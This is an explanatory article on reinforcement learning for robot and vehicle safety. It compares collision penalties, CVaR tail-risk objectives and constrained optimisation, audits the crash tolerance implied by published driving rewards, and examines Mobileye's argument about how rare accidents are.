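# Tail-risk objectives in place of hand-written safety rules for robots and vehicles

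## Penalties, constraints and tail-risk objectives

In reinforcement learning, a robot or vehicle (more often a simulated copy of one) tries actions, a program scores the results, and an algorithm shifts the machine's behaviour towards whatever scored well. Engineers who want the machine to avoid collisions can write rules, such as a top speed near pedestrians or a minimum distance to the car in front. Or they can write few rules or none, count a collision as a bad outcome, and train with extra weight on the worst outcomes, so that the machine finds its own ways to avoid them. Whether the second approach can replace the first is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the training maximises.

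A policy is the learned mapping from what the robot observes, such as camera images and speed, to what it does, such as steering and braking. At each step the robot receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The return is the total reward from one run of the policy. Rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as a crash now. Because traffic, sensors and road surfaces are partly random, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the mean of those returns. A failure is an outcome the designers want to avoid, such as a collision, a fall or a rollover. Each project sets its own definition, so a scraped bumper may or may not count.

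Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast route returns 100, or 0 if the robot crashes, which happens on 1% of runs. The slow route always returns 80. The fast route's mean return is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so ordinary training selects it, and the robot continues to crash on 1% of its deliveries.

### A fixed price on crashing

The simplest remedy is a collision penalty, a fixed negative reward of size c for a collision. The fast route's mean falls to 99 − 0.01c while the slow route's stays at 80, so the two tie when c = 1,900, which equals the reward for nineteen perfect deliveries. The robot still takes the fast route every time if the penalty is smaller, and switches entirely to the slow route if it is larger.

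OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated tasks for safety research, describes the same problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, and OpenAI had seen agents learn this in training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind the release, adds that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. The right penalty for the delivery robot could be calculated in one line only because the example included the crash probability and the value of both routes. In a real project, those figures depend on policies that have not been trained yet.

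### Averaging the worst outcomes

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that her car does not crash on average. Judging a car only by its worst possible outcome is also of little use, since a car built never to crash "would never leave the garage". They look for measures between these two extremes. Tail-risk objectives are training objectives of this kind, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes without considering only the single worst.

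The tail fraction q is the share of worst outcomes that such an objective averages. At q = 1 it averages every run and gives the ordinary mean; at q = 0.1 it averages the worst tenth. (Finance papers usually quote the confidence level 1 − q instead, so their 95% is a q of 0.05.)

Two measures that use q have similar names but behave very differently. The first, value at risk (VaR), is the largest return v for which the chance of falling short of v is at most q. For the fast route at q = 0.05, VaR is 100, because only 1% of runs fall short of 100. It would still be 100 if a crash returned minus a million. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with two options, each with three outcomes of probability 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The outcomes have costs of 1, 2 and 3 for the first option, and 1, 1.99 and ten billion for the second. At q = 0.3, the VaR of the cost is 2 for the first option and 1.99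 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second, accepting a 20% chance of a ten-billion cost to lower the VaR by 0.01.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes, so it takes the size of a disaster into account. It picks the sensible option in that example. CVaR comes from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave a practical way to optimise it, but assumed smooth distributions without jumps. A crash can create such a jump, so the general definition needs a little more care. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains that CVaR may have to count only part of a lump of probability. For example, with six equally likely losses and q = 5/12, the two largest losses fill four twelfths of the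 tail and half of the third largest fills the remaining twelfth, so their weights in the average are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

The delivery robot needs the same splitting. At q = 0.1 the worst tenth of fast runs holds the 1% that crash and another 9% that arrive safely, so CVaR is (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 100) / 0.1 = 90. Smaller values of q leave less room for safe arrivals:

| Tail fraction q | CVaR, fast route | CVaR, slow route | Route selected |
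|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 99 | 80 | fast |
| 0.1 | 90 | 80 | fast |
| 0.05 | 80 | 80 | tie |
| 0.02 | 50 | 80 | slow |
| 0.01 or less | 0 | 80 | slow |

This robot takes the slow route only if q, the fraction of worst outcomes it is trained on, is below 0.05, so training on the worst tenth does not change its crash rate.

The general formula is short. Suppose a run returns H if it goes well and L if it ends in failure, and failure has a probability p smaller than q. The worst fraction q of runs then contains all the failures, with weight p, and enough good runs to fill the rest, with weight q − p. Averaging gives

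CVaR = [pL + (q − p)H] / q = H − (p/q)(H − L).

The ordinary mean is H − p(H − L), which differs from the tail-risk expression only in lacking the factor 1/q. So when runs have two possible outcomes and failures are rarer than q, a tail-risk objective equals an ordinary mean with the loss from failure multiplied by 1/q. At q = 0.05, the robot's loss of 100 becomes 2,000, which is the same as giving a crash a return of −1,900. This matches the earlier break-even collision penalty of c = 1,900. For this robot, choosing q is equivalent to choosing a penalty c, with q = 100/(100 + c). A practical advantage of using q is that it can stay the same if someone doubles all the rewards, whereas the penalty has to double too.

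The factor 1/q can also be read as a limit on modelling error. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that a CVaR objective equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget. In the simple case, the budget lets the probability of any outcome grow by a factor of at most 1/q. At q = 0.05, the robot's crash probability may grow twentyfold, from 1% to 20%. The fast route's mean is then 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is its CVaR. A designer who suspects that the simulator understates crash probability by a factor of up to twenty has a reason to pick q = 0.05.

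The formula stops working once p reaches q. The worst fraction q of runs then consists entirely of failures, so CVaR equals L and no longer depends on the failure probability. At q = 0.1, a beginner policy that crashes on 30% of its runs has a CVaR of 0, and halving the crashes to 15% leaves it at 0. Designers want exactly this kind of improvement early in training, but the objective doesn't reward it, which is one way learning on rare losses can stall. Reducing crashes raises the CVaR only when the crash rate falls below 10%, and at 5% the CVaR is 50. Making each crash milder raises L, and therefore the CVaR, at any failure rate, but a robot that cannot yet avoid crashes may not be able to make them milder either.

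When runs have more than two outcomes, as real ones do, CVaR differs from a penalty in another way. A penalty applies to an event that somebody has named, while CVaR depends on whatever scores worst, for any reason. Ray and colleagues object to risk measures on the return because they mix up how well the robot does its task with how safely it does it. Suppose, in the example, that a blocked street cuts the slow route's return from 80 to 30 on one run in ten. At q = 0.05 the slow route's CVaR is now 30 and the fast route's is still 80, so a robot maximizing CVaR takes the fast route to avoid being late, even though only the fast route has crashes. The objection is strong wherever ordinary bad luck can reduce the return as much as an accident. The obvious answer is to make accidents score far worse than lateness, but that brings back the penalty that had to be tuned.

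To train on CVaR, an algorithm needs an estimate of the distribution of returns. It can run the policy many times and keep the worst fraction q, but at q = 0.05 only 50 runs in 1,000 contribute to the estimate. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that such estimates become unstable as the tail fraction shrinks. A common alternative is a distributional critic, a network that predicts the whole distribution of future return instead of its mean. It learns to predict aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that more data does not remove, such as whether a pedestrian steps out. It does not by itself measure epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, so some designers train an ensemble of critics and treat disagreement among their predictions as a sign of it. The difference matters for safety because a critic trained without data from icy roads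 can predict a narrow and entirely wrong distribution for them. Sarykalin and colleagues make a related point about finance, that CVaR describes extreme losses well if the model of the tail is right but can do worse than VaR on new data if it is wrong.

Majumdar and Pavone show that CVaR can also be inconsistent over time in tasks with many steps. In their two-stage example, a plan's CVaR is unacceptable at the start, even though it will be acceptable at the second stage whatever happens in between. Applying the risk measure step by step removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is harder to interpret than "the average of the worst 5% of runs". They leave open whether a risk measure can be both consistent and easy to interpret.

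### A limit in place of a price

An explicit constraint is a limit stated separately from the reward. It can apply to actions (a maximum speed), to states (no driving on the pavement) or to the amount of failure allowed. A decision problem with such limits is a constrained Markov decision process. The usual form has an expected-cost constraint, and Ray and colleagues recommend it as the standard for research on safe training. The environment produces a cost alongside the reward, say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the highest mean return among those whose mean cost per run is at most d, a limit that people choose.

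Suppose the delivery robot's owners allow crashes on at most 0.5% of runs, so d = 0.005. The fast route breaks this limit and the slow route stays below it. A policy may also mix the two. If the robot takes the fast route on a share w of its runs, it crashes on a fraction 0.01w of all runs and its mean return is 80 + 19w. The best permitted share is one half, which gives a mean return of 89.5.

Algorithms usually find that mix with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost that the algorithm adjusts during training. After each round, the algorithm replaces the multiplier λ with λ + η × (crash rate − 0.005), where η is a step size, or with zero if the result is negative. If λ starts at 0, the robot takes the fast route, its crash rate is 1%, and λ rises. Once λ passes 1,900, the slow route scores better, the crash rate drops to zero, and λ falls. After that, λ stays near 1,900, the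 robot alternates between routes, and over many rounds half its runs are fast ones. In OpenAI's car example, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate at the start, and the penalty rises until the car meets it.

A collision penalty is therefore a Lagrange multiplier that stays fixed during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position* that the multiplier method becomes training with a fixed penalty when η is zero. For the delivery robot, any fixed penalty other than 1,900 selects one route outright, which means either twice the permitted crashes or an unnecessary loss of 9.5 points of return. At exactly 1,900, the fast route alone and every mix of the two routes score 80, so the penalty does not determine how often the robot crashes. The penalty also does not specify the crash limit, because 1,900 is the correct multiplier for limits of 0.2%, 0.5% and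 0.9% alike.

A tail-risk objective does not select the even mix either. At q = 0.05, the mix has a CVaR of 72, compared with 80 for each route alone, because its worst 5% of runs are made up of crashes (0.5% of all runs) and slow deliveries (4.5%). No other value of q makes the mix the best choice.

In less tidy problems, a fixed penalty can miss the constrained solution altogether. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Adding sin x to the objective with a fixed weight instead gives x = π/2 for any weight below 1, which ignores the limit, and x = 0 for any weight above 1, which is stricter than required. At a weight of exactly 1, those two extremes tie, and both still score better than arcsin ε. They also trained a classifier that had to assign one class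 an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a working penalty, so the comparison slightly favours multipliers, but each try in such a search requires a full training run.

Multipliers also have problems. On the cosine problem, the plain update never converges, and Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping. They concede that a penalty works well for a soft preference, and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but violate it in use. For example, a robot that crashes on 0.5% of simulated runs has met the limit in the simulator but may still exceed it in the real world.

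An expected-cost constraint limits only the average, so a policy can satisfy it by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs, as Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *SteinGate*. If the cost is a repair bill and the limit is an average of 5 per run, a robot that does 5 worth of damage every run passes, and so does one that does 5,000 worth once in a thousand runs. Limiting the number of crashes instead would not help, because a dented bin and an injured child would count the same.

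Designers can respond by limiting the tail instead. A VaR constraint, also known as a chance constraint, caps the probability that the cost of a run exceeds some level. A CVaR constraint caps the average cost of the worst fraction q of runs. At q = 0.01, the robot with steady small costs has a CVaR of 5 and the other has 500, so a cap of 50 allows the first and rules out the second. Tangri and Calliess note that any policy that meets a CVaR constraint also meets the VaR constraint with the same level and tail fraction. Hakobyan and Yang (2020) apply a CVaR constraint to vehicle control in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes*, where they cap the CVaR of how far a simulated racing car intrudes into an obstacle's space. CVaR can thus be an objective or a constraint, and it is an alternative to explicit constraints only when it is the objective.

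### Why designers try tail-risk objectives

An explicit limit on crashes is often the better tool when designers can name and measure the failure, but naming it can be difficult. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about while it learns. A barrier around it, or a switch that cuts the power when someone comes close, solves the problem. But there is no obvious place to put a barrier for a machine that works among people, in many places and conditions. Ray and colleagues favour constraints, but they report other safety researchers' worry that hand-written specifications will leave out some unsafe behaviours and accidentally encourage others. They reply that a robot could learn its cost functions from human data, so people need not write every constraint by hand.

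A tail-risk objective requires designers to foresee less about behaviour. They don't have to list the manoeuvres that lead to a crash, or specify how fast is too fast on wet leaves beside a school. They must still make sure that disasters score badly, and choose q. Training then concentrates on the worst runs, including those that went wrong in ways nobody had anticipated, provided they occurred in training and the return reflected the harm. This makes the objective attractive for a robot or car in the open world, where designers cannot write a rule for every situation and an average can hide rare disasters, as the fast route's mean of 99 out of 100 does.

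## How many crashes published driving rewards accept

Training on the worst outcomes prevents crashes only if the designers' reward scores crashes worse than the alternatives. To check what published rewards implied about crashes, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and the surrounding set-up, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine rewards to test.

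### A crash, a parked car and a finished trip

The simplest check compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anybody would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where, as Knox and colleagues point out, real-world safety standards don't apply.)

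The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave its car a reward of 1 per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a collision that wrecked it. That penalty equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues put the return at 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. The crash ends the run, so the car misses the reward for the other 500 metres, but it keeps the reward it has already received. A 2020 driving system by Wang and colleagues also scored crashing above staying parked, for a different reason. Its reward was −50 for a collision and also −50 for running out of time, with further deductions for driving below the desired speed. A parked car returned about −3,711, and one that crashed halfway returned 175.

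The two rewards that passed needed a finer test, which asks how likely a crash can be before staying parked scores better. As before, H is the return when a trip goes well and L the return when it ends in a crash. Let W be the return of waiting in the parking space. A policy that crashes with probability p ties with waiting when

p* = (H − W) / (H − L).

Knox and colleagues call this tie an indifference point. Driving scores better than waiting only if the crash probability is below p*, so p* is the crash tolerance that the reward implies. At that probability, the car on average completes (1 − p*)/p* trips per crash and half of the trip that ends in the crash, so the distance per collision is [(1 − p*)/p* + 0.5] times the length of a trip.

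One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, who trained a simulated car to cross intersections. The car receives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision, and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, or 20 steps.

- A successful crossing returns 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway returns −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1.
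- Waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −100 × 0.01 = −1.

The break-even crash probability is therefore p* = (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.165, so driving scores better than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one attempt in six. At the break-even rate, the car completes 5.06 crossings per crash. Counting the crashed attempt as half a crossing, it travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or about 110 metres, per collision.

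Some of this leniency comes from the time penalty on waiting. If we assumed that waiting returned 0 instead of −1, the tolerance would fall to 7%, or one collision every 260 metres, which is still too many.

The same reward values determine how a trained car drives, even if it is never given the option of staying parked. Suppose a cautious crossing takes eight seconds, never ends in a crash and returns 0.6, while a quick crossing takes four seconds and returns 0.8 if it doesn't crash. If quick crossings crash on 1.8% of attempts, their mean return is also 0.6, so ordinary training would accept up to one crash in 55 crossings to save four seconds.

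### The human benchmark

The strictest of the nine rewards belonged to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving slowly through crowds. Its collision penalty was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. On its 40-metre routes, at about walking pace, the tolerance was 3.8% per trip, or one collision per 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which omits the v² term. The right figure is about −2,342, and it does give the published result.)

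Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates these rewards accept with a deliberately low human standard, a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. All nine rewards would accept a policy that crashed as often as that driver, and by their estimate the LeTS-Drive reward would accept one that crashed 2,000 times as often.

The benchmark combines a crash rate for drivers aged 16–17 with a multiplier of 37 for driving with at least 0.08% blood alcohol. The crash rate, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), is 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 112,000 km. Drivers in their sixties, the safest group, had one per 670,000 km. Dividing 112,000 by 37 gives about 3,000 km per crash, whereas the published ratio is 2,000.

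The multiplier is the less certain input. *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* reports that the risk of a fatal crash at 0.08% blood alcohol is at least 11 times the sober risk for drivers in general, and 52 times for males aged 16 to 20. Replacing 37 with 11 or 52 changes the benchmark to about 10,000 km or 2,200 km. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008), a reanalysis of data from two American cities, found that drinking drivers under 21 had higher relative crash risks than the separate effects of age and alcohol would predict. A multiplier estimated from drivers of all ages would therefore underestimate the drunk teenager's crash risk.

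Two other differences make the rewards look worse than they are, though probably not by enough to matter. The police never hear of many small bumps, whereas a simulator usually counts every contact, and an average kilometre of human driving is much easier than a kilometre made up entirely of intersections. But even if the drunk teenager met only one intersection per kilometre and had every crash there, that would be about 3,000 crossings per crash, compared with six attempts per crash under the reward from Isele and colleagues.

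### Letting a beginner crash

A reasonable argument for lenient penalties is that harsh ones can stop a policy from learning to drive. A beginner policy crashes often, so if each crash carries a very large penalty, the policy scores better by staying parked, where it learns nothing more. Designers may well have arrived at low penalties for this reason. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

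Knox and colleagues reply that whether a penalty is lenient enough depends on how well the car drives, so the effective penalty has to rise as the driving improves. Under the intersection reward, driving and waiting have the same mean return when the collision penalty c equals 1.8/p − 0.9, where p is the probability of a crash per attempt. For a beginner that crashes on 30% of attempts, driving scores better only if c is below 5.1. Once the car crashes on only 1% of attempts, c can be as high as 179. Holding it to the drunk teenager's standard of 3,000 km per crash requires a penalty of about 270,000, instead of the published 10. At the start of training, that penalty would give the beginner a mean return of around −82,000 per attempt, compared with −1 for waiting.

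They therefore suggest separating the true reward from the one used in training. The true reward should reflect the risk people would accept on real roads, and it should not change because a policy is bad. In training, the collision weight can start low and rise to its true value by the end. Starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well would also help. They offer this as a direction for research and did not test it.

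### Choosing q also sets a crash tolerance

The same test applies to a tail-risk objective, which multiplies the loss from a crash by 1/q in the two-outcome case. A parked car always returns W, so its CVaR is W too. Setting H − (p/q)(H − L) equal to W gives

p = q × (H − W) / (H − L) = q × p*.

Training on the worst fraction q thus multiplies the reward's original tolerance by q. A designer who picks q = 0.05 because "the worst 5%" sounds cautious has accepted a twentieth of whatever crash probability the reward accepted before. For the intersection reward, the results are:

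| Tail fraction q | Crash probability at the tie | Distance per collision | Collision penalty with the same effect in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 16.5% | 0.11 km | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.65% | 1.2 km | 108 |
| 0.05 | 0.83% | 2.4 km | 217 |
| 0.01 | 0.17% | 12 km | 1,089 |
| 0.00004 | 0.0007% | 3,000 km | about 270,000 |

To match the drunk teenager, q has to be about 0.00004, which means training on the worst run in every 25,000.

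Seven of the rewards score a crash higher than staying parked, so no value of q makes staying parked the better option. Under the CARLA reward, the worst outcome returns 501 and waiting returns 0, so driving scores better at any q, even for a car that cannot avoid crashing. A small q would still favour a policy that crashes less over one that crashes more, because finishing the route returns about 1,003.

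Knox and colleagues also suggest that a defensible tolerance might come from measuring every outcome in money, using published government figures such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of 11.6 million dollars for a statistical life. If a trip is worth 20 dollars to the passenger (an invented figure) and the only possible accident kills one person, the tolerance is 20 in 11.6 million, or one death per 580,000 trips. That may be too many for a taxi fleet, and a designer could require more caution by setting q to 0.1, which lowers the tolerance to one death per 5.8 million trips. However, q then acts as a second penalty for the same death, on top of the 11.6 million dollars.

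### Driving rewards of 2025 and 2026

The audit covered rewards from 2020 and earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a comparable set of newer ones. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that many driving rewards still used a hand-set collision penalty. They object that the penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms, and they call for a framework to validate rewards before use. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a coefficient that could help, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of runs agrees with a person's.

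Recent papers print their reward formulas, which makes a rough version of the test possible. In some of them, a crash still outscores a parked car. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues give the car up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision ends the run with a penalty of 1. Crashing halfway therefore earns about 49 points, while staying parked earns 0. They deliberately kept the penalty small so that a policy early in training isn't punished for starting to drive, and they rely on the loss of points for the rest of the route to discourage crashes. With enough simulated driving, their policy outscored two earlier learned planners by wide margins on a CARLA benchmark. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets the run continue afterwards, so a car that hits another and then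 reaches its goal scores 0.25.

Other designers get the order right but leave the tolerance high. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real traffic, scores a planned path over the next four seconds. Some researchers now train directly on this score, as in *NoRD* (2026), and *FlowR2A* (2026) gives the formula. An at-fault collision with another road user makes the score 0, and a perfect path scores 1. A stationary car gets nothing for progress but full marks for comfort and avoiding collisions, for a total of 7/12. The tolerance is therefore 5/12, or a 42% chance of a crash in every four-second scene. At that rate, a car covering 40 metres per scene would crash once every 76 metres, a much higher tolerance than that of LeTS-Drive's reward over routes of the same length. A newer version of the score lowers the tolerance to 5/16, or 31%. Where the road ahead is blocked and a reference planner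 barely moves, waiting also earns full marks for progress, and the tolerance drops to zero.

A large penalty doesn't guarantee a low tolerance either. The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. If these were the only terms and waiting scored 0, the tolerance would be 200/700, or 29%. The reward also penalises slow driving at every step, which lowers the score for waiting and so tends to raise the tolerance. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, deliberately vary the tolerance. Each simulated driver earns 0.25 per waypoint and draws a random collision weight between 0 and 1, so a collision at 10 metres per second loses one driver the reward for eight waypoints and another almost nothing.

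These are only a few research rewards, and companies that put cars on public roads may use very different ones. But these research rewards provide no evidence that tolerance for crashes has fallen close to a human standard since 2021.

The trained policies crash much less often than their rewards would permit. After training on the NAVSIM score, with its 42% tolerance, the best version of *NoRD* averaged 97.6 out of 100 on the measure of at-fault collisions. Avoiding a crash raises the score whatever the tolerance is, so training reduces crashes wherever this takes little away from the rest of the score. The tolerance matters when a safer manoeuvre is also slower, as with the eight-second crossing.

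## Mobileye's argument that collision penalties cannot secure safety

Raising the collision penalty makes a lenient reward stricter. For the intersection reward, a penalty of about 270,000 instead of 10 would have lowered the tolerated crash rate to the drunk teenager's. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that penalties this large make learning impractical, so safety rules have to stay outside the part of the car that learns. Shashua runs Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells driver-assistance chips and self-driving systems built on this separation. But most of the argument is arithmetic, so readers can check it without trusting the company.

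### A huge penalty for a rare event

Mobileye's example is overtaking. The reward for a run is −r if there is an accident, and otherwise between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car overtakes and how smoothly. The probability p of an accident on each run should be tiny, and Mobileye suggests one in a billion.

If accidents occur with probability p and carry a penalty r, they lower the mean return by pr. When pr is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one that sometimes stays in its lane. Mobileye concludes that r must be much larger than 1/p. This reverses the audit's break-even calculation by starting with the crash rate people would accept and working out the penalty it requires.

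The trouble comes from the variance of the return, which determines how many runs it takes to estimate the mean. Their Lemma 3 gives a lower bound:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

The variance of R is the mean of R² minus the square of the mean of R. Accidents contribute pr² to the mean of R², and the other runs contribute at least zero, so the mean of R² is at least pr². The mean of R lies between −pr − (1 − p) and −pr + (1 − p), so its square is at most (pr + 1 − p)². Subtracting this upper bound from the lower bound pr² gives the lemma. When p is tiny and r is at least 1/p, pr² is much larger than the subtracted term, and the variance is roughly pr².

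If p is one in a million and r is 10 million, ten times 1/p, accidents lower the mean return by 10. The term pr² is 100 million and the subtracted term is 11² = 121, so the variance is close to 100 million and the standard deviation is about 10,000. The standard error after n runs is about 10,000/√n, so estimating the mean to within 1 (one standard error) takes about 100 million runs, which would include about 100 accidents.

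Training is even harder, because the algorithm must estimate which way to change the policy as well as how good it is. The paper's method, policy gradient, multiplies each run's return by a vector that shows how to make that run's actions more likely. One accident therefore makes all of the roughly 250 decisions in a run of the paper's merging task much less likely, including the harmless ones. The millions of runs between accidents contain no direct information about accidents.

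Some cases do not need r to be "much larger than 1/p", but a smaller r does not reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the average accident penalty per run with the same relative accuracy. Suppose reckless driving gains only 0.01 per run. A penalty of 0.01/p = 10,000 cancels that gain, and the variance drops from 100 million to 100. But the algorithm must now detect differences of around 0.01, and estimating the average penalty to within a tenth of that takes 100 million runs. For any r, an estimate with a 10% error requires about 100 accidents, and so about 100/p runs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the related point that an algorithm needs 1/p runs on average to meet even one accident. This shortage of accidents, which does not depend on r, is the strongest part of their argument.

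However, p is the crash probability of the current policy, so the number of runs needed rises as the driving improves. A beginner that crashes on 1% of runs produces 100 accidents in only 10,000 runs. At one crash in a million runs, producing the same 100 accidents takes 10,000 times as many runs. The argument is therefore compatible with the many simulated cars that have learned to drive tolerably with a collision penalty. It applies to the last and longest stage of learning, from tolerable driving to driving that people would accept on public roads.

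### Why a baseline does not help

A standard way to reduce noise in policy gradients is to subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return, from each run's return. The update then depends on how much better or worse the run did than expected. A baseline that does not depend on the action being judged leaves the average gradient unchanged, because making one action more likely makes the alternatives less likely by the same total amount.

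When accidents are rare, a constant baseline barely helps, because it can remove at most the square of the mean return, 121 in the example, from a mean square of about 100 million. A baseline that varied with the traffic situation could do better by predicting a low return for a car that is already skidding towards a barrier. But the algorithm would have to learn those predictions from accidents, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the baseline's variance would then be as high as the return's.

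### The same shortage under a tail-risk objective

A tail-risk objective appears to offer a way out, since it can emphasise accidents without a huge penalty. Suppose a good run returns 1 and an accident only −1. The two-outcome formula gives

CVaR = 1 − 2p/q.

With p at one in a million and q = 0.05, CVaR is 0.99996. Eliminating accidents would raise it by only 0.00004, and the car could gain more by overtaking slightly more smoothly. Accidents lower CVaR substantially only once q falls to about p. At q = two in a million, half the tail consists of accidents and CVaR is 0. When q is below one in a million, CVaR stays at −1 and small improvements no longer change it.

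Using CVaR does not change the number of accidents available to learn from. In 100 million runs, the worst two in a million are 200 runs, of which about 100 are accidents. Accidents lower CVaR by 1, and the estimate of CVaR has a standard error of 0.1. With the penalty of 10 million, accidents lowered the mean by 10 and the standard error was 1, so the relative error is 10% in both cases. Combining a moderate q with a large penalty does not help either, because q only rescales the penalty.

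So Mobileye's argument still applies to a tail-risk objective when accidents are the only outcomes that lower the return. The objective is more likely to avoid the problem when close passes and emergency stops also lower the return, because the worst 5% of runs then contains many events to learn from. Reducing those events may also reduce accidents.

### Finding more accidents to learn from

Near misses can stand in for accidents only if they have the same causes. In a follow-up paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua doubt that they do. They criticise judging test cars by how often a human has to take over, and they expect the link between near accidents and accidents to fail in difficult, rare cases. For example, a car that cannot recognise an overturned lorry may never have had a near miss with one.

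Another reply is to simulate far more driving. A merge in the 2016 paper lasts about 25 seconds, so 100 million of them take about 700,000 hours. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, quotes Shashua as telling investors, "We can reach a billion training hours overnight". A billion hours is enough for 144 billion merges. At one accident per billion merges, that would produce about 144 accidents, enough to measure one fixed policy's accident rate to within about 8%. Training has to repeat such measurements as the policy changes, but on Shashua's figures, Mobileye could now run a calculation that it treated as out of reach in 2016.

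The 2017 paper makes a stronger objection to simulation that more computing power would not resolve. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts the accident rate of one policy to within one in a billion. They then train a new policy, which once in 100 million runs makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulated drivers do not react as real ones would, the simulator can miss all of these accidents even though it was accurate for the old policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving.

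Sampling dangerous situations more often reduces the computation needed. Suppose one run in a thousand reaches a dangerous situation and one in a thousand of those ends in an accident. Designers could use 100,000 ordinary runs to count dangerous situations, then start another 100,000 runs inside them. They would see about 100 dangerous situations in the first set and about 100 accidents in the second, whereas seeing 100 accidents in ordinary runs alone would take about 100 million runs. However, this method covers only accidents that begin in situations somebody knew how to find or generate.

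Mobileye has since published a version of the rarity argument for a different kind of learning, in which a network imitates human drivers (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*). Over T training steps, a situation with probability p adds a consistent signal proportional to pT. Common situations add noise, because drivers can respond to them in several acceptable ways and the data show only one. In a network with d-dimensional inputs, that noise grows as √(T/d), so the signal exceeds it only once T reaches about 1/(dp²). With p = one in a million and d = 1,000, that takes about a billion steps, although the situation first appears after about a million.

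They derive this for a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer and artificial data, in which nine examples in ten have a coin-flip label. They conjecture that deep networks do worse, but write that the analysis does not rule out end-to-end learning, in which a single network drives from camera images. Because p is squared, targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of steps needed. If designers show the network a rare situation ten times as often, it needs about a hundredth as many steps.

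### A learned driver above a fixed planner

The 2016 paper's solution is to take accidents out of the learning problem by dividing the policy into two parts. A learned part takes the traffic as input and outputs what the paper calls Desires. These are a target speed, a target position across the lanes and a label for each nearby vehicle that indicates whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path.

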